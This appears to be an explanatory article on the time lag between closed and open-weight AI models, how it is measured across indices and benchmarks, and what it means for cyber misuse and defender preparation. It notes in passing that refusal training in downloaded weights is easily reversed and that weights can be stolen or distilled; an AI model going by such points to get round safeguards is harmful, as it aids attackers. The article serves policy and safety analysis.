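# How far open-weight AI models lag closed ones, and what the delay means for misuse

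## What is an open-weight model, and why does its delay behind closed models matter?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a developer's computers adjust during training. They determine how the model responds to any input, so anyone who has a copy of them has the model. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes a model with 753 billion parameters, stored in 1.51 terabytes of files, which would fit on a consumer hard drive. Running a model that large takes a rack of specialised chips, but cloud companies rent those out.

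A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or through partners the developer has chosen. Users send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, without receiving the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models mostly work this way.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model and study how it came about. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full data recipe. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model and train it further. Some developers attach licence conditions to their weights, such as a separate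 agreement for companies above a certain revenue, but these are contractual terms that a criminal can ignore.

The strongest models have usually been closed, and open-weight models have reached similar scores some months later. The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to reach it. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the lag at about four months for general ability in early 2026 and six to seven months for hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The lag matters for safety because it may allow time to prepare for misuse. If a new model can break into computer systems, and for some months only its developer and a few trusted organisations can use it freely,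 they may have time to fix the systems before everyone else gets the same ability.

### The models in question

Much of the evidence on whether that works comes from five models from 2026. The closed one is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to offer it to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had already used the model for several weeks and found thousands of vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

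*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model that is unusually strong at security work. Anthropic attributes this strength to the model's skill at coding and reasoning. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its own tests showed a step up over earlier frontier models. "Frontier" means the best capability that any publicly announced closed model has reached so far.

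The four open-weight models come from two Chinese companies. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot AI released those of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking…* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold the weights back for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed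 hacking material from the model's training data. By 5 November the weights were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

An open-weight model often starts out closed. Z.ai gave paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 three days before releasing its weights, and the gap was about two weeks for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Until the weights are released, the developer has every control that a closed developer has.

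### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Every request to a closed model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor use for signs that someone is preparing an attack. It can also ban accounts and use filters to block dangerous requests before they reach the model and dangerous answers before they reach the user. When someone finds a way around the filters, the developer can fix them for every user at once. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

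OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy plan from April, adds finer adjustments for when risk rises after launch: cutting a user's quota, making them prove their identity again, or moving them to a lower tier of access. Vetted security professionals can also get a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, under closer monitoring. Anthropic has a similar scheme, which has had three levels since October 2026.

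All of these safeguards can fail. Filters miss some misuse, and a banned user can come back under another name. But a closed developer can notice a failure and respond.

Publishing the weights ends that permanently. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the weights are out, others can copy them, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Z.ai can still filter requests to its own service, but people who want to misuse the model don't need that service. At one point, Z.ai's Hugging Face model card, *GLM-5.3*, listed about 410,000 downloads in a month and linked to 37 compressed versions of the model and three that other people had trained further. Existing copies would remain even if Z.ai deleted the page. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people use or modify the model after publication.

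Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this safeguard is included in the weights that users download. It is weak protection because anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals. AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible, and safeguards did little to impede its own hacking tests of recent open-weight models. A developer that discovers the problem later can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one.

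There are still good reasons to publish weights. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work. Defenders can also use open-weight models when closed ones refuse to help. Axios reported that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its investigation because the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. The case for wanting a lag is that a dangerous ability is easier to manage while someone can still switch it off, which can be true even if open-weight models do more good than harm.

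### Why a lag might protect people

Why should the closed developers reach a dangerous capability first? Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, answer with a small model of training costs. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and *p* the performance of the resulting AI model. Better chips turn each dollar into more operations, and better algorithms turn each operation into more performance. Combining the two gives

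*p* = *f*(*i*),

where *f* improves from year to year, so that the same *i* yields a higher *p*.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In their example, a program that recognises images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same progress also raises the performance a given budget can achieve, which they call the performance effect. If a dangerous ability appears once performance passes a certain threshold, the biggest spender will reach it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest spender will have moved well beyond the threshold, and can perhaps use its stronger model to defend against the weaker ones.

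Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period", and argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on its length. In the simplest version of their model, each actor must train its own AI, so an individual might wait many years for training to become cheap enough. Open weights shorten the wait because once one developer can afford the training and is willing to publish the model, everyone with suitable hardware has the capability. For attackers who would rely on downloading a model, the critical period therefore ends with the first open-weight release that is good enough, and the lag between closed and open models is a rough measure of its length.

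In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner gave the gap between frontier models and widely available ones its best-known name, the "adaptation buffer". It is a limited time in which we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands by tracking chips, securing weights and adding technical safeguards. Toner objects only to relying on these measures indefinitely. A terrorist needs a fixed level of capability, such as enough to hack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in garden soil. Controls on access would become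 more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's idea of preparation includes training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, as well as using good AI to counter bad AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). As more developers become able to build advanced AI, they wrote, it gets harder to control which systems exist and who has them, so societies should also work on reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

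### The condition, with an example

The argument comes down to a comparison of times. For a given weakness, defenders must find the problem, build a fix and deploy it to the people who need it, and they must do all of that before the capability becomes downloadable:

time to find + time to build + time to deploy < lag.

This assumes that defenders can start on the day the closed model appears. If they have to wait for access, the wait reduces the right-hand side by the same amount. If they get access before the announcement, as some of Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, they gain time. The head start is the resulting period in which defenders can use a capability before attackers can download it.

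Suppose a closed model appears that can find flaws in the software water utilities use to control their pumps, and an open-weight model matches it 26 weeks later. The software's maker has access to the closed model from the first day. It finds the flaws in 5 weeks and takes another 3 to write and test the fixes. Nearly all utilities have installed the fixes 14 weeks after that, which is 22 weeks after the closed model appeared and 4 weeks before the open-weight model matches it.

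Changing one number can reverse the result. If the maker waits 6 weeks for access, the work ends in week 28, and some utilities are exposed for two weeks. If the lag is 17 weeks instead of 26, the exposure lasts five weeks. If AI cuts the finding and fixing from 8 weeks to 1, the total drops to 15 weeks, which is shorter than even the 17-week lag. But speeding up the search for flaws stops helping once installation takes up most of the time. A utility that needs 30 weeks to install an update is too late in all these cases, however fast the maker works.

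The deadline is less strict than the inequality suggests. Attackers need time to set up a new model and choose targets, so a fix that arrives a week late may still arrive before the attack. Utilities also install updates one by one, so missing the deadline leaves only the slowest exposed. However, a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so the period between publishing and installing it can itself be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

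When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while frontier capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months. On that estimate, the condition would not be met for all the world's software at once, but it applies to each weakness separately. A browser that updates itself is in a much better position than a pump controller that someone has to visit to update it.

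### What the argument takes for granted

Even when the times add up, the lag protects people only if several other things are true.

The delay gives defenders warning only if someone notices the capability in a closed model first. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing a developer may miss what its model can do, and that some abilities may emerge only after wide release. Dangers can also appear first outside the most expensive models. They point out that the protein-structure program AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and that biological tools of that kind could help someone design a weapon. In a recent case, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks but reported in the model card that its hacking ability still developed faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building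 working attacks, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Closed models had already scored above 76% on the same test, so defenders could know that such a capability was coming. They would have had no warning if an open-weight model had reached it first.

Defenders must also be able to use the capability, but the leading companies disagree about how many should have access. Anthropic began by giving access to a few dozen organisations. OpenAI argues in its plan that limiting such models to a very small number of partners misses the central challenge, since attackers will not wait and national security depends on thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments. It concedes that many of these organisations could not run a frontier model for security work, so it wants to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. Wider access also increases risk, because each additional user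 might misuse the model or lose control of an account.

That cost is relevant to another assumption, that attackers lack the capability during the lag. They might steal the weights, use a compromised account to reach a closed model, or train their own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. A government with enough money could train a comparable model and never publish it, in which case the date of the next open-weight release would not indicate when its attacks could begin. The lag mainly protects against people who depend on what they can download, such as criminal groups and lone individuals. Even they can do damage with older models in the meantime, as OpenAI's plan points out.

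Finally, the protections have to hold against later models. A repaired flaw stays repaired, but a filter that recognises today's attacks may be useless against next year's, and a stronger model will find flaws that its predecessor missed, so defenders have new work to do with each generation. Pilz and colleagues hope that the leading developers' continuing advantage will help, but they expect that advantage to shrink wherever extra performance stops making a practical difference. They also warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model does not help enough.

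Toner mentions a related risk, that someone may discover techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is close to an example. Its base model had been on the internet since June as part of GLM-5.2, and two months of further work by Z.ai more than doubled its score at building attacks. Few outsiders have Z.ai's skills or computing power, but for those who do, the head start may already be running out when the base model appears, before anyone has published the version that looks dangerous.

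## How is the lag measured, and why do estimates disagree?

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two to ten months, and they can differ by six months for the same model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people count, so an exact definition helps.

Suppose an open-weight model scores *S* on some index, and its weights come out on date *t*. Let *T*(*S*) be the release date of the earliest closed model that scored *S* or higher. The lag at release is

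lag = *t* − *T*(*S*).

Raschka applies this formula to the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. The lag was 64 days, counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach that score. Counting to 23 October, when Moonshot announced its model, would give 52 days. For misuse, the date of the weights is the right one, because Moonshot's controls on the model lasted until then. But Epoch AI's table of scores lists Kimi K3 under 16 July, 11 days before its weights came out.

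No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. The lag grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller. That talk comes when the lag is at its lowest. If a model starts 64 days behind and stays the best open-weight model for five months, the average lag over that time is about 139 days.

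The score gap is a different quantity from the lag. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A new closed leader widens the score gap at once but doesn't change the lag, which is measured from when closed models passed the open-weight model's score. Score gaps also depend on how the scale is built. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to IQ: modelling assumptions set the size of the intervals, so ten points near the top need not mean the same as ten points near the bottom. Stretching part of the scale would change score gaps but not the lag, for which only the order of the scores matters.

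### How the ECI puts many tests on one scale

A single benchmark can't supply *S* for long, because models from 2023 score close to zero on today's hardest mathematics tests and today's models score close to 100% on many tests from 2023. Also, no one runs every model on every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams, by estimating the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together. The ECI applies the method to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

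Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, its ECI score, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope *a* determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

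Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *a* in advance, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the scores models have received. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That is enough if the tests share some models. If one model took only an easy test and another took only a hard one, the scores of models that took both show how much harder the hard test is, and therefore how the first two models compare.

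The ECI's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get a score, since results close to zero or 100% are weak evidence of its ability. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume the frontier's steady rise, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false, but it is a useful simplification because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, though the lowest was 0.46. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from Epoch AI, removes general ability from the scores and finds a remaining pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models.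 Ho and colleagues had seen signs of this pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. An open-weight model can therefore match a closed one on the ECI and still trail it in a particular skill.

New results also change the ECI scores of existing models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in Epoch AI's May 2026 data and by 10.7 points in its September data.

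### How a gap of eight points became a lag of four months

Epoch AI reports an average score gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months for January to late May 2026. These figures seem to conflict, because at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly seven months to advance by 8 points.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's test of whether an open-weight model has caught up. Because every ECI score is an estimate, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times, using a random resample of the benchmark results each time. If the open-weight model beats an earlier closed leader in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model, finds the last date on which the closed leader was not significantly better, and counts the days since then. The reported lag is the average of these daily counts over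 the period.

This rule can greatly change the measured lag for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out on 24 April 2026 and has an ECI score of 149.2 in the September data. The earliest closed model with an equal or higher score is GPT-5, which scored 150 and came out on 7 August 2025, so the formula at the start of this section gives a lag of 260 days. But the 90% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2, so it beats GPT-5 in more than 5% of resamples, and Epoch AI's rule would count the two as level. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5. If that is also a tie, the lag is measured from 18 November at the earliest, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and it falls by more than three months, to 157 days or less.

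When Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six, which is close to seven. The 90% interval for the average score gap is 7 to 11 points. That corresponds to six to nine months if the frontier advances steadily at 14 points a year, but in practice it advances in jumps.

Six months is a better central estimate than four. The 5% rule treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one even when it is probably still behind, so four months is closer to the low end of the range the scores support. A cautious defender might still plan around four months, because overestimating the lag is more dangerous than underestimating it.

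Changes in method also make estimates harder to compare over time. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of about three months, covering the period since January 2023, also counted statistical ties as catching up. But it averaged the lag over score levels, while the 2026 estimate averages it over days. That change may explain some of the increase from three months to four.

### Public tests and private tests

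Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. A 2026 study tried to measure the difference using nine public and eight private benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of those crossings counted as a lag of 4.3 months. Many models had never been tested on a given benchmark, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each threshold, whether a missing model would probably have changed the result. If Claude judged that one would have,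 they dropped the data point. They overruled Claude several times, always to keep a point it had rejected.

About 110 data points remained. The current lag was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

One explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them to public tests. They may fail to remove test questions from the training data, or keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known benchmark goes up. Either would raise the model's public scores more than its general ability. Developers of closed models can do the same, so this explains the difference only if open-weight developers do it more, which Epoch AI finds plausible.

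Private tests may also understate the ability of open-weight models. Testers want to keep the questions secret, so they often avoid the developer's own service and use a hosting company that promises not to store requests. Such companies sometimes set up a model badly, which makes its answers slightly worse without any visible error. This would lower open-weight scores mainly on private tests. It should affect the ECI less if someone has also run the model on a good host, because the index keeps a model's best score on each benchmark across settings and hosting companies (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

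The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), CAISI ran the model itself, on rented chips and with the settings DeepSeek recommends, so a hosting company's mistakes can't explain the result. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had kept private, the model scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's own evaluations had been more favorable. We would expect this if tuning to public tests accounted for much of the difference, although this is only one model.

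Some of the difference probably has other causes. The study's private tests cover different skills from its public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks are private and show the largest lag, so it is hard to separate the effects of secrecy and subject. Two of the private sources may also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to material from the mathematics test FrontierMath, and running a closed model on the ARC-AGI tests through an online service exposed some questions to its developer. If that raised closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds too early and the measured lag is too long.

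Data quality also varies. A single independent group ran all the models in a comparable way on only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and most benchmarks have tested more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.

Tuning to public tests is probably the largest cause of the difference, but these biases make ten months, the upper end of the private-test estimate, look somewhat high. The researchers suspect that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests. They argue that all developers train their models on tasks that resemble benchmarks, while the large closed companies learn more from paying customers. They have no data to support this. If they are right, someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it gets a less capable model than its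 scores suggest.

### Lags that have not ended yet

The lag behind a closed model can't be calculated until an open-weight model matches it, and the strongest closed models are still unmatched. In Epoch AI's September data, which include models released up to 13 August 2026, the best open-weight model is Kimi K3, with a score of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6 and by 13 August had gone 161 days without an open-weight match. GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, had gone 112 days. These counts are minimum lags. An average that leaves them out will tend to be too short, because the longest lags are the most likely to be unfinished.

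The study of 17 benchmarks avoids part of this problem by assigning each lag to the date it ended. Its figure for a given month describes lags that open-weight models have just closed, so it can be compared fairly with figures for earlier months. But when an open-weight model crosses several thresholds at once, the study also counts the lower ones, which closed models may have crossed long before. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, this gave Kimi K2.5 a data point of about ten months, although the model was not that far behind the frontier. Raschka's formula uses only the model's final score and would give a shorter lag.

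When a dangerous new ability appears in a closed model, defenders need to know how long it will be until they face it in a downloadable one. Past lags predict this delay only if open-weight developers keep up the same pace.

### Closed models that the public never sees

The lag formula counts from a closed model's release, but its developer has had the model for longer. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for weeks before announcing it and then kept it from the general public, and the model does not appear in Epoch AI's September table. Epoch AI can score only models with enough published results, and it notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or competitive reasons. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and gives a similar warning.

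Outsiders can't easily correct for this. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an internal version of the index that Anthropic uses, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect it to the public version, so comparing scores between the two is unreliable.

Including unreleased models would make the lag longer, but how much they matter depends on the purpose. A comparison of developers' technical progress should count from when the closed model first has the ability, while a measure of the head start should count from when defenders can use it. For a hospital that never got access to Mythos Preview, that was when a comparable model went on general sale, or earlier if one of Anthropic's partners had already used Mythos Preview to fix the software the hospital runs. Weeks when only the developer has a model count towards the head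 start only if the developer spends them finding and fixing problems.

### The same model on different indices

The choice of index can change the estimated lag by months, even with the same formula. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the formula to version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the company's main ranking. The table below compares those results and Raschka's with the lags calculated from Epoch AI's September data when no ties are allowed.

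| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on the ECI | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 8.5 months | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.1 months (Raschka) |

The ECI gives a longer lag for the three models from 2026 but a shorter one for DeepSeek-R1, so it is not consistently the stricter index.

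The indices use different tests and combine them differently. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a few current benchmarks, which Artificial Analysis replaces as models improve. Artificial Analysis lists nine for version 4.1.1, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and SciCode, a scientific programming test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 also has nine but includes neither of these, and it weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at a quarter each. A lag measured with one version may therefore not hold in the next. The Progress Index, which Raschka uses, is meant for comparing models over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate, like the ECI, but it draws on the company's own evaluations.

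CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by about eight months, which agrees with the ECI but is far from the 2.2 months on the Intelligence Index. According to Doolpa, CAISI also used a form of item response theory, with 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Every 200 points on its scale triple the odds that a model solves a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times as high. CAISI and Epoch AI both use private tests, which may partly explain why their estimates agree.

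The formula also makes the results unstable. New closed leaders can be released months apart, so a small change in an open-weight model's score may match it with a much older or newer closed model. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 scores about four points higher than o1-preview, so its lag is counted from the release of OpenAI's full o1 model in December 2024. Raschka counts from the release of o1-preview and gets a lag of 130 days.

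These differences make it unwise to infer a trend by comparing lags from different indexes. A single index can also mislead. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as one distance hides which abilities the models have. An average over science questions, office work and programming may be a poor guide to how soon criminals can download a model that breaks into networks, so researchers measure the lag in hacking with separate tests.

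## How has the general lag changed since 2023, and what drives it?

The general lag fell from more than a year to a few months between 2023 and early 2025. Since then it has gone up and down, and researchers disagree about whether it is still shrinking. In November 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch AI study that found open-weight models were about a year behind. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the lag at four or eight months, depending on the test. The table compares these estimates with later ones.

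| Published | Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | Several benchmarks | about 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023, ties count as catching up | 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | 4 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | Length of the tasks a model can complete | up to 8 months |
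| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average for January to May 2026, ties count as catching up | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 on CAISI's tests | 6 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, Progress Index | 2 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, at release | 6 months |

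The drop from twelve months to three in the first two rows comes mostly from a change of method. The October 2025 average goes back to January 2023, so it includes the months that the 2024 study described. It also has a wide 90% interval, from 1.1 to 5.3 months. To find out whether the lag itself changed, we have to follow one measure over time or look at individual models.

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

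OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the study TIME reported, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched it in July 2024, about 16 months later. Epoch AI later concluded that DeepSeek-V2 had statistically tied with GPT-4 after 14 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that open models also took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

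Yet Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release. Both figures can be right, because the 16 months measure how long GPT-4's level went unmatched, while the 71 days count from GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The best closed models had barely improved between those two releases. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. Meta therefore had to reach a level only slightly above GPT-4's, and for a few weeks in the summer of 2024 Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

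OpenAI reopened the gap on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. At the end of the year, Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best open-weight model on two tests that Epoch AI ran, but it trailed OpenAI's o1 by 20 percentage points on difficult science questions and by 29 on competition mathematics. The widest lag yaroslavvb finds on the Intelligence Index is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

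DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 25 days after V3. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, so the lag more than halved in under a month, though the two figures come from different indices. *How far behind are open models?*, the 17-benchmark study described in the previous section, also finds the smallest lag around R1's release. The narrowing didn't extend to every kind of work. On WeirdML, neither R1 nor its May 2025 update matched the first closed reasoning models, and no other open-weight model had done so eleven months after o1-preview.

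### A trend or a cycle?

AISI found that the lag narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025. After that, whether it kept narrowing depended on the test. AISI's four-month estimate comes from well-known benchmarks. Its eight-month estimate, which it calls an upper bound, uses tests from METR. This non-profit measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. AISI suggests that the difference may come from tuning to well-known benchmarks, or from open-weight models having more trouble with long tasks.

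Later researchers disagree about how the lag has changed. The study of 17 benchmarks finds that it has grown since R1 on both public and private tests. In February 2026, Lambert thought it was holding steady at about six months. yaroslavvb finds that the lag on the Intelligence Index shrank to between two and three and a half months in 2026.

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, make the boldest claim that open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model. They describe a cycle in which a company makes a breakthrough, pulls ahead, and loses its lead as others work out what it did. They argue that this cycle is speeding up, with catch-up time halving from one era to the next. In the reasoning era, catching up took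 8.5 months, ending with the May 2025 version of R1. In the current era, in which models work as agents that write code and use computers, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 6 months.

The halving is based on only three eras and on the debatable choice of Opus 4.5 as a starting model. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and did better on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, so it is the better marker of the frontier. With GPT-5.2 as the target, catch-up time fell by about 30%, from 8.5 months to 6. Cloutier and colleagues rule out one possible distortion, that closed developers now release their models later because they spend longer on safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after its training ended. For Anthropic's Mythos, they estimate a wait of 114 days before the public got Claude Fable 5.

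CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released 187 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, a lag of about six months. In the spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. The two-month improvement is weak evidence that the gap narrowed, because the earlier evaluation included visual puzzles, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly (46% against 79% for GPT-5.5), and the later one left them out. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, within the margin of error of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44%, so open-weight models had made no measurable progress in that skill in two months.

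By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out, but it still revived the idea that the lag was about to disappear. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months between Chinese and American models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reported his argument and noted that Kimi K3 trailed only the most recent closed models on Artificial Analysis' ranking. However, a model can rank just below the newest models without having a short lag.

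Straight-line forecasts of the lag have done badly. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through past lags on one benchmark, which put the lag at zero around 3 December 2026. The post presented this as a joke and went on to check 18 measures. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher than Amazon Ergo, so Ergo's 175-day lag doesn't show that the general lag has started growing again. Raschka lists Ergo as the leading American open-weight model, about three months behind the Chinese leader.

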